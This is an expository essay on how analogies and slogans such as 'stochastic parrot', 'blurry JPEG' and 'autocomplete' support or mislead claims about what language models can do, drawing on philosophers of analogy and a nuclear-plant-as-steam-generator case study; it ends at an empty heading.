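# Analogies and Summary Descriptions in Judging What AI Can Do

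## What analogies and summary descriptions claim

People often judge what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by comparing it to something familiar, such as a calculator, a student or electricity, or by summing it up in a short phrase. People do both with other subjects too, and scientists, philosophers and lawyers have argued from comparisons since antiquity. Much of the current dispute over what AI can do concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

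The sentences "a language model is autocomplete" and "a nuclear plant is a steam generator" can each be read literally or as a comparison. Read literally, the first correctly puts language models among the programs that continue a piece of text. Phones have used language models for this purpose, and in the Carnegie Council's interview *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender*, the linguist Emily Bender counts autocorrect and T9, the word-guessing system of old keypad phones, among their uses. Read as a comparison, the sentence likens ChatGPT to the suggested words above a phone keyboard. The hearer then applies to ChatGPT what they know about those suggestions, which are only a word or two long, often wrong, and no use for repairing a computer program.

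"A nuclear plant generates steam" is true as a description, since a reactor heats water to make steam that drives a turbine. But someone who hears it as a comparison to a boiler may assume that the plant costs about as much as a boiler, or does about as much harm when it fails.

The literal reading can be checked by asking whether the description is true and what it leaves out, while the comparison has to be checked by asking whether the two things are alike in the respects that matter to the conclusion. It is a mistake to defend the sentence on the literal reading and then draw conclusions from the comparison. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* makes roughly this complaint about "spicy autocomplete" and similar phrases, which it classes as "highbrow misinformation" that is rarely false but always misleading. "Always" is too strong, since a true phrase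 misleads only if the hearer then expects the wrong things.

Deflationary descriptions, such as "glorified autocomplete", use simple or low-level terms, often with "just" or "merely", to suggest that a system can do little. Other descriptions, such as "superhuman reasoners" and "proto-agents", are flattering. Lin (2026) discusses all three phrases in *Six misconceptions about large language models* and argues that both kinds of description mistake a real feature of the systems for the whole.

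### The parts of an analogy

An analogy compares two things by matching parts or relations of one with those of the other. The more familiar thing is the source and the less familiar one is the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives analogical arguments this form: the source S resembles the target T in certain known respects; S has some further feature Q; therefore T has Q too, or something like it. The conclusion can be false even when all the premises are true, so the premises can support it, strongly or very weakly, but cannot prove it.

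The standard example comes from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that the other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth. The encyclopedia lays out his argument using Mars. The labels in the left-hand column below come from John Maynard Keynes. The middle row is a modern addition, since Reid listed only similarities.

| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
| --- | --- | --- |
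| Positive analogy (known likenesses) | orbits the sun, has a moon, turns on its axis, is subject to gravity | orbits the sun, has moons, turns on its axis, is subject to gravity |
| Negative analogy (known differences) | oceans, thick air | no oceans, thin air |
| Neutral analogy (not yet known to hold or fail) | supports life | ? |

The conclusion is always drawn from the neutral row. The philosopher Mary Hesse added a distinction between the horizontal relations in such a table, such as the one between Earth's moon and Mars's moons, and the vertical relations within a column, such as whatever connects having a moon with having life. The argument's strength depends heavily on the vertical relations, which Reid's list leaves out.

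The comparison between a phone keyboard and a chatbot can be sorted into the same categories. Both continue text using patterns learned from earlier text (positive). They differ greatly in size, in how much preceding text they take into account and in how their makers modified them after they learned those patterns (negative). The keyboard cannot carry out a plan of many steps, but the comparison doesn't establish whether the chatbot shares this limit (neutral). Someone who uses the analogy to conclude that it does is assuming the answer.

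### Four uses of a comparison

A comparison can serve only to illustrate an idea. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) introduces language models by describing a reader who reaches the bottom of a page in mid-sentence, after the words "a loss to know how to", and thinks ahead to "destroy" or "find" but hardly considers "sandwich". This shows that some next words are likelier than others, and the example would still help explain that idea if human reading turned out to work quite differently.

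An analogy can also suggest a hypothesis. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. From this similarity, he guessed that meperidine might also kill pain. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people confirmed his guess and supplied most of the evidence for it.

People also use comparisons to argue for a conclusion, and these arguments vary widely in strength. Engineers have predicted stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flow in a system of pipes. The same equations govern both, so within the limits of idealisation the inference is close to a calculation. Reid claimed only that it was "not unreasonable to think" that there is life on other planets. Darwin held that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight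 degree", which was enough to justify testing it against the facts.

Finally, a comparison can frame a debate by settling what people ask about before anyone argues for anything. In Konstantinidis's example from education, people who talk of students as vessels think of teaching as filling them, while those who talk of students as explorers think of the teacher as a guide. Frames can direct research for decades. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as resonant tuning forks and searched their spectral lines for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body, until quantum theory explained the lines differently.

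Only the third use offers the comparison as a reason to believe something, so only that use has to be a good argument. Criticizing a teacher's illustration for failing to prove a point he never drew from it would be pedantic. But the uses overlap in practice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes of discovery and justification in science. A lecturer may compare a chatbot to a phone keyboard to explain prediction, and a listener may later cite the comparison as evidence that a chatbot cannot reason.

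### How developers build a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give the example of "metaphysics", which OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) handles as "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The cat is on the", the token "mat" should get a high probability and most others almost none. The model outputs these probabilities, and separate software uses them to pick one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The software may take the most likely token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

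Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine the probability it gives each possible next token. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion of them. The parameters start out random. For each position in a huge body of text, the training program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next and computes a penalty of −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over billions of steps. The procedure doesn't specify how the model should arrive at good predictions.

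A model with this training alone is a base model. It continues text, so given a question it may well continue with more questions. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a score, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. More recently they have added training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that must pass tests. Post-training changes the same parameters that hold what the base model learned, which is why Lin objects to picturing it as a removable filter. The finished model still produces a distribution over next tokens, but it no longer estimates how an average web page would continue.

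The public uses a deployed system, which combines a post-trained model with standing instructions, memory, and software that lets it search the web, run code or call other tools. The software treats some of the model's output as commands, carries them out and feeds the results back as new text. This can greatly improve or worsen performance without changing the model. Lin cites a test of up-to-date factual questions on which GPT-4's accuracy rose by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent when the system supplied retrieved documents with the question. "Language model" can therefore refer to a base model, a post-trained model or a whole product, and a comparison that suits one may fit another badly.

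### Where the "parrot" and the "JPEG" came from

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a March 2021 conference paper in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. Most of their answer concerns costs and harms. They discussed the energy used in training, web text that overrepresents dominant views, and data sets too large to document. They also worried that researchers were wasting effort on beating benchmarks, and that readers would mistake machine-made text for the words of someone accountable. The University of Washington's UW News announced the paper as a review of the risks of the technology's rapid growth.

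"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduces the parrot late, in a passage on why text from language models seems coherent to us. It describes a language model as stitching together linguistic forms from its training data, according to probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random in line with probabilities, so the authors were not claiming that models copy text verbatim. They reasoned that language pairs form with meaning, and that the training text contains only form. This was one part of the paper, but they stated it without hedging, and also wrote that no actual language understanding takes place in these systems.

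Bender and her co-authors applied the phrase "stochastic parrot" to a system that predicts strings of text. In a 2024 interview, published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalled that when they wrote the paper, most people used language models as components, for instance to pick the most plausible of several candidate transcriptions of a recording. She said she and her co-authors felt on "thin ice" in writing about generated text at all. She now also applies the phrase to Google's AI-written search summaries. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, her co-author Margaret Mitchell has since written that whole "AI systems" do not count as stochastic parrots. Others have turned the phrase into a general theory. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) remarks that people often apply it to models quite unlike those of 2021, and argues against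 a stronger thesis, that statistics of word co-occurrence and similar surface patterns ultimately explain everything a model does.

The other famous slogan began as an explicit argument by analogy. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) starts with a Xerox photocopier that, in 2013, labelled three rooms on a copied floor plan as 14.13 square metres, although the original gave a different area for each. To save space, the copier had stored a single copy of labels that looked alike. Chiang, a science-fiction author, asked readers to imagine compressing the whole web to one per cent of its size by keeping only statistical regularities. Exact quotations would be lost, and a program that rebuilt text from what remained would sometimes produce readable, plausible falsehoods, as the copier had. He concluded that ChatGPT's fabrications are unsurprising and that its paraphrasing makes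 it seem to understand more than it does.

He also wrote that lossy compression would no longer be the right analogy if models began to produce text good enough to train new models on. Developers have since begun to train regularly on model-written text that they have filtered or checked, which at least partly meets his condition. Within a week of the essay, a computer science blog post, *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), offered a competing analogy. It argued that training removes the randomness from human writing, as a juice maker removes water from orange juice, and that generation adds randomness back. Both analogies involve removing something, but readers expect a JPEG to have lost detail that mattered and concentrate to have kept the substance.

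### Kinds of capability claim

People usually use slogans like these to support a capability claim, which is a claim about what a system can do, how reliably and under what conditions it can do it, or what it could never do. The kind of claim matters because each kind needs different evidence.

One genuine success is enough to show that a system can do something now. GPT-3 could add five-digit numbers in this sense. Chiang reports that it got about ten per cent of such sums right, and that most of its correct arithmetic answers appear nowhere on the web, so it was not simply reciting them.

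Calling a system reliable is a claim about how often it succeeds at stated tasks in stated conditions. GPT-3, for example, was reliable at two-digit arithmetic but very poor at five-digit arithmetic. Lin complains that enthusiasts infer a stable competence from a striking demonstration without measuring it. The conditions include the people involved. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, yet doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those without it, a difference that could have been chance. In a later trial, which reorganised how doctor and machine combined their assessments, the doctors scored between 82 and 85 per cent, against 75 with conventional resources.

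A claim that a system could never do something is far harder to support, because it covers every future version, however its makers train or equip it, and a single success refutes it. Bender and Gebru's paper makes such a claim when it argues that generated text could not rest on any model of the world, because the training data held only form. Millière and Buckner object to in-principle claims of this kind in general, because a model's design and training goal are often not enough to establish what it has learned, while experiments on the trained model may be. Anyone who inferred from GPT-3's failures at arithmetic that language models could never add would have been wrong. Those failures came partly from an incidental detail, the way numbers were split into tokens. GPT-3 received "940" as one unit but "941" as "9" and "41".

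Some claims are forecasts that a system will or will not do something soon. They need a trend or a record of comparable past cases as evidence, and should preferably include a date. Chiang made such a forecast when he described an AI that writes good prose from its own experience of the world as "far beyond our prediction horizon".

Ordinary wording often leaves it unclear which of these a speaker means. In April 2026 the policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science described language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". That could refer to current products or to all possible ones. "It's just autocomplete" is ambiguous in the same way. A lawyer who says it may mean that the product she uses makes too many mistakes to be trusted with a contract, or that nothing built on next-token prediction will ever draft a sound one. An audit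 of this year's contracts could establish only the first claim.

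## When a similarity supports a conclusion

Anyone who supports a capability claim with a comparison is using the argument form described above. Good arguments can have this form, such as "lightning resembles the sparks in a laboratory, so a metal point will attract it", but so can bad ones, such as "whales resemble fish, so they have gills". A good argument therefore needs something more than the form, and the traditional suggestion is that it needs many similarities.

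### Counting likenesses

In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that every resemblance between two things, unless we know it to be irrelevant, makes the conclusion more probable, and that differences make it less probable. By his estimate, if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the probability is 0.9 that they will agree in any given further one, provided we already know a good deal about both. He thought a naturalist could use this rule on a new plant very like a familiar one. Reid could not have used it for the planets, because he knew hardly anything about them compared with what he did not know.

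The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the entry on analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that nobody knows how to count similarities. "Mars orbits the sun, as the Earth does" is one similarity, but someone could as easily list the shape of the orbit, its direction and its plane as three more. The people who draw up such lists have also usually taken a side. Advocates of the analogy look for similarities and critics look for differences, so the list is far from a random sample of properties.

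Even a perfect count of similarities would not support a conclusion if the similarities were irrelevant to it. Peter Achinstein made this point in 1964 with swans and line segments. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments. Each thing has the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but these shared rules give no reason to conclude that line segments of the same length do too.

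Mill excluded likenesses we know to be irrelevant, but counting likenesses cannot show which ones are relevant, so we have to know that before we start. Mill also noticed that likenesses can count against a conclusion. The Moon seemed to lack water and a proper atmosphere, without which animals cannot live on Earth. Any life on the Moon would have to depend on whatever makes it different from the Earth, so the more the Moon resembled the Earth in other ways, the less reason there was to expect life on it.

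### What a relevant likeness does to a probability

An example with invented numbers shows what makes a similarity relevant. Suppose a laboratory has 100 new compounds and 20 of them kill pain, so the probability that a given compound kills pain is 0.2. A chemist picks one and notices that it is a white powder, like morphine. If half of the painkillers and half of the other compounds are white powders, then 10 of the 50 white powders are painkillers, and the probability is still 0.2.

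Now suppose the compound makes the tails of mice curl, as morphine does and as meperidine did in Schaumann's laboratory. If 16 of the 20 painkillers and 16 of the 80 other compounds have this effect, then 16 of the 32 tail-curling compounds kill pain, and the probability that the compound is a painkiller rises to 0.5.

Statisticians express the difference as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the feature if the conclusion is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the conclusion is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

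odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds that the compound is useful start at 1 to 4. The white powder has a ratio of 0.5/0.5 = 1, so it doesn't change the odds. The curled tail has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises them to 4 to 4, or even. A difference can be treated the same way. If the chemist found one that was four times as common among the useless compounds, the starting odds of 1 to 4 would fall to 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06.

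The calculation also shows why long lists of similarities can impress people more than they should. A second feature with a ratio of 4 would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, but only if it were independent of the first. If every compound that curls a mouse's tail also stiffens it, the stiffening is another similarity to morphine but adds no evidence once the curling is known.

Real analogies seldom come with numbers like these. Franklin had only one kind of lightning, not a set of cases he could count like the chemist's 100 compounds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha adds that people usually know the similarities before they draw the analogy, so they have no new evidence with which to revise a probability, and that a new hypothesis may not have a starting probability to revise. Some Bayesians, including Wesley Salmon, therefore use analogy only to show that a hypothesis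 deserves a starting probability high enough for later observations to be able to establish it. The arithmetic is useful for explaining what relevance is, but there is no basis for assigning a likelihood ratio to "ChatGPT is like a phone keyboard".

### Causes and correlations

Mary Hesse, whose horizontal and vertical relations appeared in the table of Earth and Mars, tried in 1966 to specify which similarities are relevant. She required the vertical relations to be causal, meaning that the shared features must be causally connected, in the source, to the feature someone wants to infer. Reid's argument fails this test because it leaves out the vertical relations.

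Franklin's argument about lightning was good, but it also fails this test. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Both give light of the same colour, move swiftly and crookedly, are conducted by metals, melt metals, set fire to inflammable substances and kill animals. Sharp points attract the electrical fluid. Franklin did not know whether they also attract lightning, but he thought it probable and ended, "Let the experiment be made." According to the biographical entry *Franklin Benjamin*, he later showed by experiment that lightning is electrical, and he based the lightning rod on that result and on his findings about pointed conductors.

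Nobody in 1749 knew of a causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, so Bartha concludes that a strong correlation in the source can be enough. Franklin chose his likenesses much better than Reid did, so his list is not clear support for Mill's counting. Few things other than electricity have all twelve properties, so together they were evidence that lightning *is* electricity, and if it is, whatever draws electricity to a point should draw lightning as well. Reid's likenesses included orbiting the sun, which is weak evidence of life because many lifeless bodies do it too.

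Hesse's condition may exclude some good arguments, and it also lets in some bad ones. The philosopher of science John Norton gives several examples in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Sound waves need air and water waves need water, and these connections are clearly causal. Nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves must also have a medium, which they called the ether. Physicists abandoned the ether after Einstein's theory of relativity. The earlier physicists understood sound and water waves well enough, but they wrongly assumed that all waves need a medium.

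Hesse tried to catch such failures by also requiring that the two sides not differ in anything essential. For example, scientists had modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. A flowing fluid is conserved, but they later discovered that heat is not, since it can turn into work. Hesse held that this discovery made the analogy unacceptable. Bartha objects that a difference is essential only relative to some conclusion. An argument that heat is a substance fails if heat is not conserved, but someone who only wants to know which way heat will flow between two bodies may not need conservation.

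### Systems of relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a different way to pick out the similarities that matter. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) observed that a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something, whether or not both are cylinders. She distinguished attributes, which belong to a single object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between objects (the planets revolve around the sun). When people compare the atom to the solar system, they carry over the relations but not the attributes, so they conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus but not that the nucleus is yellow.

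People don't carry over every relation in an analogy, though. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people apply only the difference in mass to the nucleus and the electron. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a system in which the masses, the distance between the bodies, their attraction and the motion of one around the other all constrain each other. If a planet outweighed the sun, for example, the sun would revolve around the planet. Temperature isn't part of this system. Her systematicity principle states that people are more likely to carry over a relation that belongs to such a system than one that stands alone.

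This has held up well as an account of how people understand analogies, but it works less well as a measure of how strong an analogical argument is. Bartha shows why with an example from the planetary scientist Christopher McKay. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Mars is frozen today but was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars matches Antarctica more fully than ancient Mars does. A rule that rewards the fuller match would therefore rate life on Mars as more likely now than it was then. This is backwards, because cold hinders life and the rule doesn't distinguish causes that help from causes that hinder. The Antarctic microbes show that life can survive the cold, which removes one objection to life on Mars, but the cold itself doesn't make life there more likely.

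In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) says that matching relations only generates candidate inferences. People then have to check that an inference is consistent with the rest of the match, doesn't contradict what they know about the target and, if they have a goal, is relevant to it. She also reports that researchers still disagree about whether causal analogies need a separate kind of processing, as Lee and Holyoak have argued. On either view, the quality of the match does not determine whether the inference is true.

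The same article gives a reason to distrust the first comparison that comes to mind. In a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino, people who had seen popular films such as *Jurassic Park* had to invent a persuasive analogy for a new situation. Each situation had the same underlying structure as one in a film. 70 per cent of participants used the film when the new situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. Experts are better at recalling cases that share only a structure. Someone using a chatbot for the first time sees words appear one after another in a box, and will probably think of other things that look like that.

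### The connection and what could break it

Bartha's own account starts from the vertical relations and has two requirements. The first is a *prior association*, a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. The second is a *potential for generalization*, which means there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. The features that the connection depends on are critical, and any others are secondary at best.

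Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, uses a test case from school geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes whose edges have the same total length, the cube should have the largest volume. To evaluate this argument, Bartha first writes out why the result holds for rectangles. If the sides are *x* and *y*, the fixed perimeter means that *x* + *y* = *c* for some constant *c*, so the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). This is largest where its derivative, *c* − 2*x*, is zero, which gives *x* = *c*/2. Then *y* = *c*/2 as well, so the rectangle is a square.

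The proof for rectangles uses a formula for the area, a formula for the perimeter, the fixed perimeter, and a theorem about where a function reaches its maximum. Each of these has a counterpart for boxes, including a theorem for functions of two variables. Bartha considers this enough to make the conjecture about cubes plausible before anyone has proved it. The conjecture can be proved the same way. The volume is *xy*(*c* − *x* − *y*), and setting both partial derivatives to zero gives 2*x* + *y* = *c* and *x* + 2*y* = *c*, so all three sides equal *c*/3.

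Rectangles and boxes differ in their number of dimensions, which seems about as essential as any difference between shapes. The proof still applies to boxes because none of its steps requires exactly two dimensions. So to find out whether a difference is critical, we have to look at how the similarity leads to the conclusion.

Connections come in several kinds, each with its own weak points. Easwaran's review of Bartha's 2010 book, *By Parallel Reasoning*, gives the example of beta-blockers. These drugs affect animals' heart rates by blocking adrenaline receptors. Adrenaline affects the human heart through the same receptors, so the drugs should affect people similarly. This argument runs from cause to effect, and it would fail if something in the human body stopped the drug from reaching the receptors. Joseph Priestley argued from effect to cause in 1769. There is no net gravitational force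 inside a hollow sphere, because gravity weakens with the square of the distance. There is also no electrical force inside a hollow charged sphere, so he proposed that electricity weakens in the same way. His argument would be weaker if some quite different law had the same effect. Other analogies rest on what a thing is for, as when archaeologists interpret an ancient tool, or only on a statistical association.

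The main objection to Bartha's account is that an argument can pass too easily. One shared critical feature is enough, as long as nobody knows of a critical difference, so the less we know about the target, the more easily an argument passes. Easwaran had this worry for much of the book, but he says that an argument about used cars mostly dispelled it. Suppose a buyer is considering a car she knows is a red 2006 Toyota Prius, and she hears of a second car that she knows only to be a red Toyota. It would be irrational to rule out the second car, because for all she knows it is just like the first. But if she is considering the red Toyota, she doesn't also have to consider the Prius, because she may be interested in the red Toyota only because it might be a 2009 SUV, which the Prius is not.

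I would be a mistake to buy the second car on this basis, of course.

### Local facts in place of general rules

Norton thinks the search for general criteria will never end. Hesse's account needs a test for what counts as a cause, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Bartha's account distinguishes several kinds of connection, each with its own conditions, but still relies on someone's judgement at crucial points. Norton thinks these problems arise because there is no general principle by which things alike in some respects tend to be alike in others. Each good analogy works because of a particular fact about the two things, which he calls the "fact of analogy".

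His clearest case is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that bright points appeared on the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, then grew and joined the lit part. Mountain peaks on Earth also catch the sun before the plains below them do, so he concluded that the bright points were peaks. Some of them lit up more than a twentieth of the Moon's diameter from the edge of the sunlight. He treated the ray that reached them as one side of a triangle and calculated that the highest peak stood about four miles above the surface.

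This inference is sound because straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. Once Galileo accepted this, he no longer needed the comparison with the Earth. Norton remarks that a head turning towards a lantern would have served as well, since the light catches the tip of the nose first. Galileo also saw depressions on the Moon that look like seas, but they contain no water. The Moon is no less similar to the Earth in this case, but while the laws of optics connect a moving shadow with a raised surface, nothing comparable connects a large dark hollow with water.

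If Norton is right, we find out how far to trust an analogy by investigating the things it compares. Engineers did this with the Reynolds analogy, which holds that a fluid flowing through a pipe loses momentum and heat to the walls in similar ways. Momentum loss is much easier to measure, so engineers would like to calculate heat transfer from it. The analogy amounts to an equation, *f*/8 = St, in which the friction factor *f* measures momentum loss and the Stanton number St measures heat transfer. Engineers tested the equation by measuring both sides, not by judging how similar heat and momentum are. It fails for smooth flow and for turbulent liquids, and it is a rather poor approximation for turbulent gases.

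Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule, and that when an analogy turns out to be right, people nearly always find a fact that covers both sides. But they often find that fact only after drawing the analogy. A student can see that the result about rectangles makes the one about boxes plausible without knowing the general theorem for any number of dimensions, and if she knew that theorem she would not need the analogy. The physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, because that was what they were trying to find out. On Norton's account, they had no reason to investigate this, but Bartha thinks they did have a reason, even though they were wrong.

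Norton and Bartha disagree mostly because they describe different stages of an inquiry. Bartha describes what makes an analogy reasonable to pursue at the start, and Norton describes what makes it trustworthy in the end. An early argument that Bartha would defend should therefore lead to the kind of investigation Norton recommends. Norton quotes the logician Stanley Jevons, who advised in 1879 that we ought "never to rest satisfied with mere analogy" but should look for the laws that govern the case.

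### Worth investigating, or probable

A "plausible" conclusion can be one that is fairly likely or one that only deserves a closer look. Bartha distinguishes these meanings and claims only the second, weaker one for arguments that pass his test. The used-car buyer has a reason to call the seller, but she doesn't yet know whether the car is probably a good one.

An analogy can make a conclusion worth investigating without making it probable. For example, comparing a language model to a blurry JPEG suggests that it has lost details that mattered, while comparing it to frozen concentrate suggests that it hasn't. Both suggestions can be worth investigating, but they can't both be probable if they are about the same details, since two incompatible conclusions can't each have a probability above one half.

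Many comparisons between AI systems and other things can justify running a test but don't make a conclusion probable. Someone notices a likeness, perhaps a real one, but doesn't know how it relates to the ability in question, or whether the connection would survive a large change in scale or training. To call the conclusion probable, we need more evidence, such as measurements of the system itself or a record of how often the same thing happened in comparable cases, which forecasters call a reference class.

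An analogy can still be valuable for the tests it prompts. Easwaran describes how the comparison with Earth guided research on Mars for generations. It led people to ask whether Mars had air and liquid water. The analogy looked much weaker when they found that Mars lacks them, and stronger again when they learned that it had both several billion years ago. Some scientists then suggested that life on Earth began in tide pools, which raised the question of whether the moons of Mars are too small to cause tides. Reid's argument was weak, but people learned a great deal by trying to find out what was wrong with it.

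Astronomers had to wait for better telescopes and spacecraft to answer questions about Mars, but a person who wonders whether a chatbot can summarise a contract can usually give it twenty contracts and check the results that afternoon. When a question can be tested this quickly, it makes little sense to rely on an analogy. Analogies have more of a role in questions about systems that nobody has built yet, because there is nothing to test, but that is also where it is hardest to know whether an analogy holds.

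### Four working questions

Hesse, Gentner, Bartha and Norton disagree about whether a general theory of analogy is possible, but in practice their accounts lead to much the same questions about any particular argument:

1. What exactly does the argument infer about the target?
2. What produces that feature in the source?
3. Is the same producer, or something that does the same job, present in the target?
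4. Is there a critical difference, which would stop it from having the same effect?

People most often skip the second question. For example, someone might hear that a nuclear plant is a steam generator and assume it must be cheap, like a boiler, without asking what makes a boiler cheap.

The questions apply equally to comparisons that make AI look more capable. A person might reason that a calculator is a computer and never gets a sum wrong, so a language model, which also runs on a computer, will get sums right too. The inferred feature is reliable arithmetic, which a calculator has because its circuits carry out a fixed procedure for adding, not because it is a computer. Nobody built such a procedure into GPT-3, and its failures at five-digit sums are good evidence that it had not learned a reliable one. But a deployed system that passes the sum to a calculator program does contain the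 right procedure, so the inference is much better for that system. The fourth question remains, since the model might copy a digit wrongly or not use the calculator at all.

The second question is harder to answer for the phone keyboard. The keyboard may be unable to carry out a long plan because its program only predicts the next word, or because the program is small and uses little of the preceding text. Every such keyboard has both properties, so only experiments on large models can show which one is responsible. A large language model may well share the limit if it comes from predicting the next word, but may not if it comes from the program's small size.

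## A nuclear plant described as a steam generator

A nuclear plant is an easier case than a phone keyboard because engineers know what produces each of the plant's features. When someone describes the plant as a steam generator, engineers can tell which of the resulting expectations are right and why.

### From uranium to electricity

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees the country's civilian reactors. Its *How Does a Nuclear Power Plant Make Electricity?* begins with the plant's output, which it explains using an electric motor. Electricity makes a motor spin, and spinning the motor by other means produces electricity. In a nuclear plant, steam rushes through a turbine, which works somewhat like a windmill, and the turbine spins the generator. The steam then enters a condenser, a metal box the size of a house with thousands of cold-water pipes running through it. The steam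 turns back into water there, and pumps return the water to be heated again.

Uranium atoms in the fuel rods split in a chain reaction, which heats the rods, and the rods heat the water. The NRC mentions that a coal-fired boiler could also supply the heat.

American plants use two designs. In a boiling water reactor, the water boils around the fuel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. In a pressurised water reactor, the water around the fuel stays liquid because it is under a pressure of about 2,000 pounds per square inch, more than 60 times that in a car tyre. This hot water flows through tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them.

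Engineers call the vessel that holds these tubes a steam generator. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Steam Generator Tube Issues*, one can stand 70 feet (21 metres) tall, weigh 800 tons and contain 3,000 to 16,000 tubes, whose walls also keep the radioactive water away from the steam. Boiling water reactors have no such component. Only some nuclear plants therefore have steam generators, but any nuclear plant can be loosely described as a steam generator, and people use that loose description in arguments.

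### Right and wrong expectations

Suppose someone knows coal plants well but knows nothing about nuclear plants except that they also generate steam. The table compares what this person would expect of a nuclear plant with the facts. The figures are for the United States, except for the accident, which happened in Japan.

| Question | Answer suggested by "steam generator" | Actual answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
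| How much of the heat becomes electricity? | About a third, as in a coal plant | About a third |
| Does it need cooling? | Yes, a lot | Yes, somewhat more than a coal plant |
| What machinery makes the electricity? | Turbine, condenser, generator | The same |
| How much fuel does a kilowatt-hour take? | About half a kilogram | About 2.5 milligrams |
| Does the heat stop when operators shut it down? | Yes, almost at once | No, it continues for months |
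| What waste is left? | Ash and smoke, in huge amounts | A small mass of highly radioactive solid |
| What can a bad accident do? | Start a fire or burst a boiler | Melt the fuel and force people out for miles around |
| Does it raise a risk of nuclear weapons? | No | Yes, through the fuel |

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) measures efficiency by the heat rate, the heat a plant uses to supply one kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 British thermal units (Btu), so dividing 3,412 by the heat rate gives the efficiency. The EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source* lists 2024 averages of 10,018 Btu for coal and 10,443 Btu for nuclear, or efficiencies of 34 and 33 per cent.

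The EIA puts both kinds of plant in a row labelled "Steam Generator", which is a good label for predicting efficiency. The row also includes gas plants that only burn gas to raise steam, which convert 33 per cent of the heat into electricity. Combined-cycle gas plants, which run a gas turbine and then use its exhaust to make steam, convert 45 per cent. Knowing that a plant is a plain steam plant therefore helps more in predicting its efficiency than knowing that it burns gas.

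Nuclear and coal plants both have to get rid of the two-thirds of their heat that doesn't become electricity. The EIA notes that gas, nuclear and coal plants all have to cool the steam leaving the turbine back into water. A coal plant loses some heat up its chimney, so a nuclear plant's cooling system has to remove somewhat more heat per kilowatt-hour.

A coal engineer would also recognise most of the turbine hall. The NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual* describes turbines, a condenser, pumps and heaters for the returning water, and explains that in a pressurised water reactor this side of the plant contains little or no radioactive material. The engineer would have more to learn at a boiling water reactor, where the steam reaching the turbine has been in contact with the fuel.

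The comparison fails badly for fuel. The EIA's *Total Electric Power Industry Summary Statistics, 2025 and 2024* shows that American plants burned 415 million short tons (377 million tonnes) of coal in 2025 to make 735 billion kilowatt-hours, or 0.51 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Reactors made 785 billion kilowatt-hours. The US Department of Energy says they produce about 2,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and they must take in about as much new fuel, or about 2.5 milligrams per kilowatt-hour. Coal plants therefore use roughly 200,000 times as much fuel by mass for the same electricity. The ratio would be smaller if it counted the ore mined to make the nuclear fuel.

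### Heat after shutdown

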